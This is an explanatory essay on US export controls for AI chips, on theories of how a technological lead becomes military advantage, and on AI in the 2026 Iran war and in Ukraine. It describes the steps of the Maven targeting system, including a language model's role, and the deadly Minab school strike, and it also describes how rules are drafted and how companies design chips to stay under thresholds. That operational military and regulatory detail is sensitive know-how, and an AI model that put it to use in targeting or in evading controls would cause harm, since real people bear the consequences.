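# Technological lead, military advantage and export controls on computing hardware

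## What do export controls on computing hardware restrict, and why?

An export control is a law that requires sellers to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Britain banned the export of textile machinery in the eighteenth century (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*). During the Cold War the United States and its allies applied export controls to computers, and since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the advanced chips that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI).

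The theory behind these export controls is that computing power becomes military power, so a country that cannot get the hardware will have weaker armed forces than it otherwise would. Little of that theory appears in the rules, which are mostly technical descriptions, with numbers, that exporters check a product against to see whether it needs a licence.

### Lists, classification numbers and licences

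Computers and chips are dual-use items, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules for them, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to BIS's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, the regulations also cover purely civilian goods and some military goods too minor for the separate munitions rules.

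The most important items are on a control list, an official list of items that need a licence for export to some destinations, each defined by technical criteria. The American list, the Commerce Control List, has ten categories, which the University of South Alabama's *Examples of dual-use items* sets out from 0 (nuclear) to 9 (propulsion and space vehicles). Each entry has a classification number, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips. The 3 stands for the electronics category, the A for physical equipment and components (D would mean software and E technology), and the last three digits for the particular entry. Entry 4A090, in the computers category, covers computers that contain such chips. Entries of this kind usually set a threshold, the value of a technical measure at or above which the control applies.

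Whether the sale of a listed item needs a licence depends on the reason for the control and on the destination. China, for instance, belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. BIS can also restrict exports of unlisted items. It can refuse a licence for an unlisted item going to a military user, and it keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and organisations to which exports need a licence.

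The exporter applies to BIS, which has nine days to act on the application or pass it to other departments. State, Defense and Energy may all review it. Fergusson and colleagues write that a reviewing department has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and that a department that doesn't respond in that time is treated as having no objection. A department that disagrees with the outcome can appeal through two higher committees and finally to the President.

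Whether a chip can be exported depends as much on how officials review license applications as on the technical threshold that makes a license necessary. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless the exporter gives them a reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each sale on its merits. Until January 2026, a presumption of denial applied to sales to China of Nvidia's H200, the company's second-best AI chip at the end of 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), written for members of Congress, notes that some lawyers regard such a presumption as "effectively barring" exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then moved the H200 and similar chips to case-by-case review, on condition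 that an independent laboratory in the United States first confirms that they stay within set technical limits. Sales that had been nearly impossible became possible, although the chip's entry on the control list had not changed.

### Goods made outside the United States

Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so export controls that covered only shipments from the United States would miss most of the chips they were meant to restrict. US law therefore extends to some foreign-made products under two rules. Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign-made product is subject to American controls if it contains more than a small share of American content. The foreign direct product rule can apply even to a product with no American content. As Congress described it in a 2024 law on Iran, codified in the U.S. Code, the rule covers a product made abroad directly from specified US technology or software,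 and also the output of a foreign plant if the plant, or a major component of it, is itself a product of such technology. A chip designed in Shanghai and manufactured in Taiwan can therefore need a US licence because the factory's machines were made with US technology.

BIS applied this rule to the Chinese company Huawei in 2020 and extended it to more chips and chipmaking equipment in 2024. In November 2026, BIS kept the version for advanced computing items in force worldwide, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

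The same November rule also addresses a different gap, which is that a Chinese company need not import a chip if it can rent time on one in a data centre elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Sellers now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another D:5 country. This is quite a departure for a body of law about shipments, because the rule partly restricts a service.

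### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

When only one country restricts an export, the sale mostly goes to a foreign competitor. The United States and its European allies therefore set up the Coordinating Committee, or CoCom, in 1949 to agree on what to withhold from the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. A sister committee for China followed in 1952. American controls were usually stricter than the common list, and American companies complained that European and Japanese firms took their business. From 1969 Congress required the government to consider foreign availability, meaning whether buyers could get enough comparable goods elsewhere to make a control pointless.

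CoCom ended in 1994. Its much looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, adopted its founding text in July 1996 and has 42 participating states, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. CoCom had a named adversary, whereas the new arrangement's stated aim is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods by anyone (Wassenaar Arrangement, 2012). Members cannot block one another's sales. They decide by consensus, so Russia, which is among the participants named beside the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists*, can hold up any new entry. The lists still change, most recently at the December 2025 plenary meeting. But the United States introduced its AI chip controls in 2022 on its own authority, and it negotiated separately with Japan and the Netherlands over chipmaking equipment.

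Evans's doctoral thesis, *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2009), identifies three assumptions behind all such cooperation: that governments can know whom to direct the controls against, can control the international transfer of technology, and can define the items. The end of the Cold War made it much harder to agree on whom to direct the controls against. The tests for putting an item on a list include whether governments can control its transfer and whether they can define it.

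### The tests for listing an item

Wassenaar's test for dual-use goods dates from 1994, with amendments in 2004 and 2005, and fills about half a page of the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compilation of Best Practice Documents* (2018). The goods to control are those that are "major or key elements" in a country's own "development, production, use or enhancement of military capabilities". A footnote ties "military capabilities" to the arrangement's list of munitions, so the question is whether the item matters for making or operating recognised weapons and military equipment. Participating states should then evaluate the item against four further criteria:

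- its availability outside the participating states
- the ability to control its export effectively
- the ability to write "a clear and objective specification" of it
- whether another control regime already covers it

The criteria are stricter for more closely watched items. An item on the Sensitive List must be a key element "directly related" to advanced conventional military capabilities, and one on the Very Sensitive List must be "essential" for the most advanced of them. The criteria are not weighted and include no method for choosing a threshold. For the two sensitive lists, a note adds only that states should develop the parameters case by case.

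Section 1758 of the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires an ongoing process among government departments to identify emerging and foundational technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States" and that certain existing controls do not already cover. The section defines neither "emerging" nor "foundational". Officials must consider how far the technology has developed in foreign countries, how controls may affect its development in the United States, and how effectively controls would limit its spread. The Commerce Secretary must at a minimum require a licence to export the identified technologies to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo, with some listed exceptions. The State Department must also propose that the relevant international export control regime add the technology to its controls. If the regime has not done so after three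 years, the responsible agency may decide whether national security justifies continuing the US controls without it.

Wassenaar's "major or key" test applies to the weapons of the country that receives the item, while "essential" in Section 1758 applies to the security of the country that sells it. Security is much broader and could include economic strength, so "essential" is not necessarily the stricter test. Section 1758 is also only one basis for imposing controls. The Act's general policy, set out in the U.S. Code, allows restrictions on items that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country to the detriment of US security, but only after full consideration of the economic impact. The same policy acknowledges that unilateral controls on widely available goods are generally less effective.

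Wassenaar's demand for a clear and objective specification has strongly influenced computer controls. A customs officer cannot judge a processor's military significance by inspecting it, but can check any of the many numbers on its data sheet.

### What the numbers measure

The oldest of these measures is operations per second, the number of additions, multiplications and similar steps a machine can perform each second. Control lists use a theoretical peak, which an exporter can calculate from the design. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) point out in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* that actual speed is lower and varies with the task.

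A count of operations is hard to interpret without the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. Physics simulations commonly use 64 bits because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. AI can use much less precise arithmetic, often 16 or 8 bits and sometimes 4, and many chips roughly double their speed each time the bit length halves. Successive official measures treat bit length differently. The limits of the 1990s used millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) has counted 64-bit arithmetic since 2006. Total Processing Performance (TPP), the main measure for AI chips, multiplies operations by bit length.

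Arithmetic is often not what holds a chip back. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip moves data to and from its memory, and its importance depends on whether the chip is training a model or running one. Training means adjusting the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, by passing enormous amounts of data through it. Running the model, also called inference, means using the finished parameters to produce answers. Suppose that a model has 100 billion parameters of 8 bits each, or 100 gigabytes in all, and that the chip must read every one of them to produce each fragment of a word. If the memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes per second, a single stream of text cannot exceed 40 fragments per second, however fast the chip calculates. (Serving many users at once spreads the cost of each reading, which is why operators do it.)

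Large models also need more than one chip. A cluster is a set of independent computers joined by a network and software to work on a single problem, and the interconnect is the link that carries data between the chips or machines. Clusters complicate per-machine thresholds because a buyer may be able to combine permitted machines to exceed the limit. How well this works depends on the interconnect, especially in training, where chips must constantly exchange results.

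Nvidia's products for China show why these distinctions matter. After the 2022 controls, the company made the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the interconnect cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). When BIS controlled the A800 too, Nvidia released the H20, which has fewer processing cores than the H100 it is based on but keeps very fast memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them.

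### From hardware to military advantage

Even if the specification is perfect and every exporter obeys it, the control improves security only if five further claims are all true. Any one of them could be false even if the other four are true.

| Link | Claim | Questions that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The control keeps the listed machines from the country | Can the country make, smuggle, rent or replace them? |
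| Computing capability | Without those machines the country has less useful computing | Does the listed measure match real performance? Can clusters or better software make up the difference? |
| Application | Some military task needs that much computing | What is the least computing that will do the job? Does the country have the other inputs, such as data and expertise? |
| Fielded system | The armed forces can turn the application into equipment and units in service | Do they have the money, the organisation and the training to adopt it? |
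| Military advantage | The system improves the country's prospects in fighting or deterrence | Does it still do so once opponents have adapted? |

Nuclear weapons are the classic worry about supercomputers, and the risk depends heavily on whether a country has material from past nuclear tests. People designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules, so a basic weapon needs no controlled computer. Simulating a nuclear explosion does take a great deal of computing, but McLoughlin and Fergusson explain that it also takes data and computer codes that come partly from real tests. Few countries have carried out such tests, and all of them guard this material closely. A country without it cannot put a fast computer to this use. A country that has tested can use one to reduce or even remove the need for further tests, which helps it hide its progress. Because the risk from the same machine ranges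 from minor to serious depending on the country, a threshold on the machine cannot capture it, and regulators have to rely on country groups and licence reviews.

McLoughlin and Fergusson describe battlefield management software that combines reports from many sources at once and requires high-performance computers to develop, but runs on commercial laptops in the field. Export controls might slow the development of such software but would do very little to restrict its use.

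The listing tests cover this chain unevenly. Foreign availability and the ability to control exports both apply to the hardware link. Together they amount to controllability, which is how far a government can prevent the spread of an item, given who makes it, how many exist and how easily a buyer can replace it. The clear specification applies to computing capability, and "major or key elements" to the application. The tests cover little beyond the application. No criterion in either test deals with whether the importing country's armed forces could adopt what the computing makes possible, though much military history suggests that technical advantages are lost at this stage.

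The current controls have motives besides limiting military use. The Congressional Research Service lists among their stated aims sustaining the American lead in advanced chips and AI, slowing China's efforts to build a self-sufficient chip industry, and countering China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which seeks to put commercial technology to military use. An official who mainly wants to preserve a commercial lead could still favour the controls if that lead did not carry through to fielded military systems, but the military case for them would fail.

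## How does a technological lead become military advantage?

A technological lead is how much earlier one side has a technology than its rival, or how much better its technology performs at a given date. Officials who restrict exports of computing hardware hope to widen both. In a war, though, advantage depends on the equipment that units have in service and what they can do with it. Conversion, the process of turning a technological lead into an advantage in fighting or deterrence, can take decades or fail.

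Scholars disagree about which step matters most. Andrea and Mauro Gilli stress how hard it is to copy a modern weapon. Michael Horowitz looks at whether an armed force has the money and the organisation to adopt an innovation. Stephen Biddle thinks how troops fight matters more than their weapons, and Jeffrey Ding thinks spreading a technology through the economy matters more than having it first.

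### An illustration: the fielded lead

Suppose that two countries are developing the same weapon. The technical lead is the number of years between the dates on which each has a working version. Each country then needs a fielding time, in which it buys the weapon in quantity, trains crews and reorganises units. So:

fielded lead = technical lead − (leader's fielding time − rival's fielding time)

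All the figures below are invented, and all are in years.

| Case | Technical lead | Leader's fielding time | Rival's fielding time | Fielded lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow leader | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Slow leader, very fast rival | 3 | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| Export controls delay the rival's working version by two years | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| The leader fields two years faster | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

In the "slow leader" case, the leader has a working version of a weapon in year 0 and fields it in year 5. The rival has a working version in year 3 and also fields it in year 5, so the leader's three-year head start gives it no lead in the field. If the rival needed only one year to field the weapon, the leader would be a year behind despite having invented it. In this case, export controls that delay the rival by two years help the leader exactly as much as a reform that saves the leader two years.

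The formula leaves out a lot. Forces grow gradually, so a weapon has no single fielding date. The rival may not want the same weapon, and a weapon can achieve very little even after it is fielded.

### Why modern weapons are hard to copy

Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that major weapons are now too complex for latecomers to catch up by copying finished designs and skipping the mistakes that led to them, which economists have often considered an advantage of starting late. A combat aircraft of the 1930s had hundreds of components, and one of the 2010s has around 300,000. These parts affect one another, so designers discover many faults only in testing. The knowledge of how to fix them stays with the teams that did the work, and much of it is never written down, so stolen blueprints contain only part of what a factory needs.

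They compare Germany's attempt to imitate the British battleship HMS *Dreadnought* with China's attempt to imitate the American F-22 stealth fighter. Britain commissioned *Dreadnought*, which made earlier battleships obsolete, in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service about three years later. The F-22 entered service in 2005. China's J-20 followed twelve years later, in 2017, even though Chinese hackers had stolen a lot of data about American aircraft. Engines were a persistent problem for China.

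But a rival may not need to copy anything. China has invested heavily in missiles that threaten American carriers and airbases, and a superior fighter is much less useful if missiles have cratered its runway. Gilli and Gilli could reply that such missiles depend on complex systems of their own. To hit a ship at sea, for example, a country needs satellites or radars to find it and a network that passes on its position in time. This is a good reply for ships, but it is weaker for airbases because they don't move.

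Their argument is also about making weapons. A country that can buy or smuggle finished chips doesn't need to copy them, so complexity protects a lead in computing hardware only if rivals can't get the chips themselves.

### Aircraft carriers and the capacity to adopt

Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) argues that once an innovation has been seen to work, whether other countries can take it up depends on their adoption capacity, meaning the money and organisational ability it demands. A critical *Book Review* in the *Yale Review of International Studies* explains both demands in his theory. The financial demand is mostly the cost of each unit, and it is lower for technologies that also have civilian uses. The organisational demand is for changes in doctrine, education and training.

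Horowitz estimates an armed force's organisational capital from how broadly it defines its task, how much of its budget it spends on experiments, and how long it has gone without losing a major war or going through a change of regime. He considers older organisations more rigid. The more money or organisation an innovation requires, the more slowly it spreads. According to Princeton University Press's summary of his book, expensive innovations tend to favour countries that are already powerful, while cheap ones threaten them. Innovations that require a lot of reorganisation give the first country to adopt them a longer advantage.

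Britain had the first ship with a full-length flight deck, in 1918, and Japan designed its first carrier, *Hosho*, largely with British help, according to *Midway Sheer Luck or Better Doctrine*. But by the Second World War the American and Japanese navies were well ahead in carriers. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* argues that all three navies had similar technical opportunities, and that the Royal Navy fell behind because it failed to adapt its command structure and doctrine. For most of the period between the wars it did not even control its own aircraft, which belonged to the Royal Air Force. Practice on deck mattered too. In trials, the British carrier *Eagle* could keep only six aircraft in the air at once because the crew took so long to position each plane for launch.

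The historian Geoffrey Till, cited in *Naval Air Operation*, instead attributes much of the British lag to the country's strategic environment. The Royal Navy expected to fight largely in European waters, within reach of land-based aircraft, whereas the Pacific was vast and had few airfields. Breaking Defense (2023) points out that American planners had also identified Japan as their main Pacific competitor as early as 1905, which gave their experiments a definite problem to solve. The same article calls carriers a rare case in which the dominant power kept its status through a military revolution. That is true only if the dominant power was the United States, since Britain had the world's largest navy in 1918 and lost that position.

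The *Yale Review* critic's more basic complaint is that Horowitz never properly defines organisational capital. Without a proper definition, it is easy to infer that a navy had enough of it just from the navy's success. The critic adds that countries which badly want a weapon tend to get it, as North Korea did with the nuclear bomb despite its poverty. Horowitz's claim is more modest than this suggests, since he holds only that money and organisation are necessary. The charge of circularity also seems overdone, because a researcher can score experimental budgets and years since the last defeat before knowing the outcome. Those scores may not measure the right thing, however.

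Horowitz, like Gilli and Gilli, expects demanding innovations to spread slowly, but they differ over who has the advantage while that happens. Gilli and Gilli argue that complex weapons are hard to copy and that experience builds up with the leader, while a latecomer starts without it, so leads should last. Horowitz argues that the leader may be an old and rigid organisation, and that a latecomer may find it easier to change. In the case of carriers, Britain led but two later adopters overtook it.

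Which of them is right probably depends on whether the technology is harder to build or to use. Any leading navy of the 1920s could produce a carrier hull. The British made theirs from an unfinished ocean liner and the Americans from a coal ship. The hard part was working out how to launch, recover and use the aircraft, and a newcomer could do that better than the leader. The hard part of a stealth fighter's engine is building it at all. Export controls can prolong a lead in production, but they can't help a leader whose own forces are slow to reorganise.

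### The battle of 73 Easting

Biddle's *Military Power* (2004) argues that the effect of better weapons depends on how the opposing army fights. Since the early twentieth century, firepower has been too lethal for soldiers to survive massing in the open. Armies that have adapted use cover and concealment, spread out, and move in small groups while other weapons suppress the enemy. They also combine infantry, armour and artillery to offset the weaknesses of each. Biddle calls these methods the modern system of force employment. Mastering them protects an army fairly well even against better weapons, while an army that hasn't done so becomes more vulnerable with every improvement in range and accuracy.

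The theory grew out of an attempt to explain why the American-led coalition lost so few troops in the 1991 Gulf War. It lost 240 of 795,000, a rate less than a tenth of Israel's in the 1967 war. Most people credited technology. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle 1996) tested that explanation on a single engagement, the Battle of 73 Easting. On 26 February 1991, three American cavalry troops (units of 20 to 30 armoured vehicles each) ran into a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard in a sandstorm. They destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire.

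Researchers from the US Army and two defence institutes had reconstructed the battle minute by minute. Biddle used runs of Janus, an Army combat simulation, that replayed the battle with particular features changed. Two of these features were Iraqi mistakes. Crews had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, and forward posts had sent no warning. Two others were American technologies: thermal sights, which show hot objects through dust and darkness, and the systems that gave coalition aircraft control of the sky. One run also made the American advance clumsier than it had been. The simulated American force had 68 armoured vehicles.

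| Iraqi mistakes | American side | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Both (as in the real battle) | As in the real battle | 2 |
| Poor positions only | As in the real battle | About 2 |
| No warning only | As in the real battle | 5 |
| Neither | As in the real battle | Almost 50 |
| Poor positions only | No thermal sights | 39 |
| Both | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Both | No thermal sights or control of the air | 40 |
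| Both | Full technology, strung-out formation | More than 25 |

In the simulation, correcting only one mistake hardly helped the Iraqis. Correcting both raised American losses from two vehicles to almost 50 and cut Iraqi losses from 86 to about 30. If the effects had simply added up, American losses would have risen only to about five.

Each Iraqi mistake was enough by itself to let some American technology work at full strength. The sand mounds were visible from thousands of metres away on the flat desert and barely slowed a tank round. In the run without mistakes, Iraqi tanks wait below ground level with only the commander's hatch showing, and move up a ramp to fire when the commander sees a target, which in a sandstorm happens only at short range. Until then there is nothing for the thermal sights to detect, so a range advantage of more than 1,600 metres is no help. Warning mattered because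 weeks of air attack had taught Iraqi crews to shelter away from their vehicles, so an unannounced ground attack caught many tanks empty.

The simulation's results depend on its assumptions, some of which were generous to the Iraqis. Janus gives every soldier American-level skill unless the user enters a mistake. The Iraqis in the almost-50 run are therefore American-quality crews with Iraqi equipment, which is a much bigger change than better digging and a working radio. The Army's own runs gave the Iraqis simpler positions, with the turrets always exposed, and produced results much closer to those of the runs in which one mistake remained. None of the runs Biddle describes takes technology away from the Americans while the Iraqis make no mistakes, so the runs do not measure how much the technology is worth against a skilled enemy.

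Biddle also notes that the US Marines attacked with 1960s tanks that mostly lacked thermal sights, yet lost fewer tanks than the Army did. He adds that at the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, an expert opposing force with simulated Soviet T-72s almost always beat visiting units with the newest American tank, the M1A1.

The political scientist Daryl Press objected that either better technology or better skill would have been enough on its own. At Burqan, Marines with old equipment beat off an Iraqi attack, and at Wadi Al Batin, Press argued, Iraqi guns could not pierce the M1A1. Biddle (1997), in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, replied that Burqan was a defensive battle, which is much easier than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi Al Batin, at least 76 T-72s scored between four and 11 hits at point-blank range, and the Iraqis still destroyed four M1A1s. The reply is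 convincing on the M1A1 but less so on the larger question, because Press wanted to explain a one-sided victory and Biddle one with unprecedentedly low losses. Skill without a large technical advantage may well be enough to win.

In the same reply, Biddle suspected that the result would have been much the same if the Iraqis had used American equipment with the same lack of skill. If so, export controls that deny advanced hardware to an unskilled army gain little. They could matter more against a skilled army, which would know how to exploit its opponent's mistakes.

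### French and German tanks in 1940

The fall of France is hard to explain by comparing the two armies' equipment. The historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, in *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (2005), counts 3,254 French tanks against 2,439 German ones in May 1940. More than half of the German tanks were light models, while the French Char B1 bis had armour up to 60 millimetres thick, which most German tank guns could seldom pierce.

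Germany put its tanks into ten armoured divisions, with infantry, artillery and engineers that could keep up with them. France spread many of its tanks among the infantry, and its heavy armoured divisions were only months old. On 14 May one of these divisions reached the German bridgehead near Sedan in time to counterattack, but its commanders scattered the tanks along some 20 kilometres of front to block roads.

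This is much as Biddle would predict, but part of the German advantage was technical. In most French tanks the commander sat alone in the turret and had to load and fire the gun as well as direct the crew, and many French tanks had no radio. German medium tanks had three men in the turret, and radios were far more common. A regulator who ranked the tanks by armour and calibre, the easiest measures to write into a control list, would have wrongly put the French tanks ahead.

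The case fits the other theories reasonably well too. Although the Treaty of Versailles had barred Germany from owning tanks, German industry caught up within a few years, as Gilli and Gilli would expect with such simple machines. Horowitz's measure of organisational age is meant to capture the difference between the German army, which had lost the previous war and rebuilt itself almost from nothing, and the French army, which had won it. On Biddle's figures, the Gulf War coalition's loss rate was less than one twentieth of the German rate in Poland and France. Superior skill brought victory in 1940, but winning with losses as low as the coalition's also required the technology of 1991.

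Critics now challenge Biddle most strongly over Ukraine. In *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Military Times, 2023), Biddle estimated that Ukrainian artillery, guided by drones, caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, against three in the Second World War and two in the First. That looked like steady growth in lethality, limited by dispersion, cover and jamming. The estimate assumed that artillery caused 85% of casualties. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026), an essay by the former Ukrainian defence minister Zagorodnyuk, reports that by April 2026 drone units, with a fifth of Ukraine's personnel, were inflicting more than 80% of enemy casualties.

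The 2023 figures therefore no longer describe the war, but it is less clear whether the theory has failed. Zagorodnyuk attributes the success of Ukraine's drones mainly to units using them in large numbers, in networks and with constant changes, which is a matter of force employment. A sceptical essay in War on the Rocks makes a similar point about cavalry, which it says dominated medieval battlefields because the Roman institutions that had produced disciplined infantry had collapsed.

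### Spreading a technology through the economy

Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about economic power, on which military power depends in the long run. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, have uses in almost every industry. Ding finds that how widely a country uses them matters more to its rise than dominating the newest industries, which is a common explanation. Wide use, in Ding's account, depends on a large supply of ordinary engineers.

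In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, the most scientific industry of the day, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. It had spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to become the leading economy. It never overtook the United States, where businesses adopted computers more widely.

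However, a country can have a large economy without having a strong army. In 1914 the United States had the world's largest economy but only about 100,000 soldiers, and the troops it later sent to France fought largely with French artillery and aircraft. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Ding and Allan Dafoe use the history of electricity to argue that general-purpose technologies do change armed forces, but late and through many uses at once, and that the countries with the strongest industrial base in the technology gain most. The United States of 1944 fits that account very well, but such slow gains are little help to a country that is defeated in six weeks, as France was in 1940.

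If Ding is right, the most important measure is how much useful computing a country's firms and engineers have, and a control that blocks only the very best chips may barely change it. A control that limited the total supply could significantly weaken the rival's military, but only after many years. The leader would also lose much of the benefit if its own firms were slow to adopt the technology.

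### The American precision-weapon programme

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union and its allies had far more tanks in Europe than NATO did. Harold Brown, the US Defense Secretary, and William Perry, his head of research, set out to offset those numbers with electronics. They backed stealth aircraft, airborne radar that could track vehicles far behind the front, and munitions that guided themselves to their targets. The United States led in the microelectronics these systems required, and CoCom restricted exports of that technology to the Soviet bloc. This case fits the theory behind today's controls more closely than any other in history.

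Soviet theorists quickly recognized the importance of networks of sensors and precision weapons, which they expected to give early adopters advantages "greater than an order of magnitude", as Zagorodnyuk recounts. The Soviet Union never gained such an advantage. It had the concept but lacked the electronics, which is consistent with Gilli and Gilli's argument, and it was poor at spreading computers through its economy, which is consistent with Ding's. The export controls may have contributed to this failure, but their effect is very difficult to separate from that of weak Soviet industry.

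Even the United States, which had the technological lead, was slow to turn it into military advantage. American aircraft first dropped laser-guided bombs in combat in 1968. When the Gulf War began 23 years later, the airborne radar was still in development and flew on two test aircraft. Guided weapons made up less than a tenth of the munitions that American aircraft dropped in that war.

How much the air campaign achieved is still disputed. It destroyed about 48% of Iraq's tanks in the theatre, but less than 24% of those in the Republican Guard, the force that fought hardest. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts argued that air power had "blinded, bloodied, pinned down, and frustrated" the Iraqi army before the ground war started. Biddle answered that the army still moved about five divisions into the coalition's path after the ground attack began. He accepts that air power was important, partly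 because fear of it led Iraqi crews to leave their tanks at 73 Easting. But the Iraqis also fought poorly in the long war with Iran, when they faced no serious threat from the air, which suggests that bombing did not cause their incompetence.

American confidence in the technology survived later setbacks. Malkasian writes in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* that few saw the fighting in Mogadishu in 1993 as a sign of the limits of air power, and that the Kosovo air campaign then seemed to confirm what air power could do.

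The programme was intended for a war with the Soviet army that never happened. If it deterred Soviet leaders, it did so because their own theorists believed in it, and they could believe in it before most of the weapons were in service. A technical lead may therefore deter an opponent years before the weapons are fielded, provided that the opponent knows about the lead and takes it seriously.

The American lead in precision lasted a long time, and it ended when others found simpler ways to achieve precision than rebuilding the American system. Zagorodnyuk writes that precision at long range is no longer expensive or scarce, since simpler components and open-source software now do what once took the resources of a state. Russia has recently launched almost a thousand long-range drones in a single night, using a type that Iran pioneered. Ukraine builds many of its own from commercial parts.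 Gilli and Gilli's argument about copying does not rule out this way of catching up, and controls on the most advanced hardware would do little to prevent it.

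## What has AI changed in recent wars and armed forces?

AI took about nine years to reach large-scale use on the battlefield, compared with more than twenty for American precision weapons. The United States and Israel began a war on Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used AI to help choose targets and struck more than 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours, but the war was still going on nine months later. In Ukraine, both sides have used AI in drones, and each has had to counter the other's improvements. The two wars give some evidence of how far a lead in AI becomes an advantage in fighting, and of what prevents it from doing so.

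### How the Maven system chooses and assigns targets

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. The project's main product is now the Maven Smart System, for which the data company Palantir supplies the software. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank, and Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describe how it works. A strike goes through roughly these steps:

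1. The software puts satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data on one map. In 2024 Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources.
2. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, draw yellow boxes around possible targets. Analysts confirm or reject the labels.
3. Commanders sort the targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, answers questions and looks for patterns across thousands of detections. During the war this model was Claude, from the company Anthropic.
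4. An algorithm proposes aircraft or missiles for each target and ranks them by distance, fuel and time to strike.
5. An officer orders the strike from the same screen.
6. Users review the damage, and the software can produce a new target list within minutes.

Much of the gain comes from getting rid of clerical work. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the Iraq war, though this compares performance in exercises with performance in combat.

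It is hard to say how many of the first day's 1,000 targets were due to AI. CSIS says the figure is ten times what was possible before Maven, but that number also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were in range and how much planners had prepared in advance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Central Command maintains a target list compiled over decades, and that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps officers identify points of interest.

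The pace of strikes also fell after the first day. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, or a third of the first day's rate. The software had presumably not slowed, so the supply of aircraft, munitions and worthwhile targets probably limited the pace.

AI also helped to protect aircrews. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by an Air Force officer, cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who said AI had cut the time to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. This may well be the clearest reported benefit of AI in the war. Pilots know how to respond to a warning about a missile battery, but the warning is worth little after half an hour.

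### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, reports that at least 157 people were killed, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Walls had since separated it from the base, it had its own entrances, and satellite images showed a playground. But the main American targeting database still listed the site as a military facility.

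The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings. Lawmakers say an investigating officer submitted a first draft of the report in April, according to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the department would withhold it until after the midterm elections. It was still unreleased on 26 November, more than three weeks after the vote (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). President Trump said of the strike, "I don't think it was us" (Associated Press, 2026).

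Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials, and their emphasis has shifted. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and that human error was more likely. Albergotti's sources went further, saying the compound would have been a "deliberate" target, which people select long in advance and check again a day or two before the strike. If the reviewers had noticed something odd, they would normally have asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images. By this account, AI could have prevented the strike, since even an internet search would have turned up the school.

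In July, CNN's sources said that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that the intelligence on some targets was badly out of date. The warnings appeared in the Pentagon's target-development platform, and the commanders ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An analyst had also noticed the changes at the Minab site years earlier, but the analyst's note never reached the targeting database.

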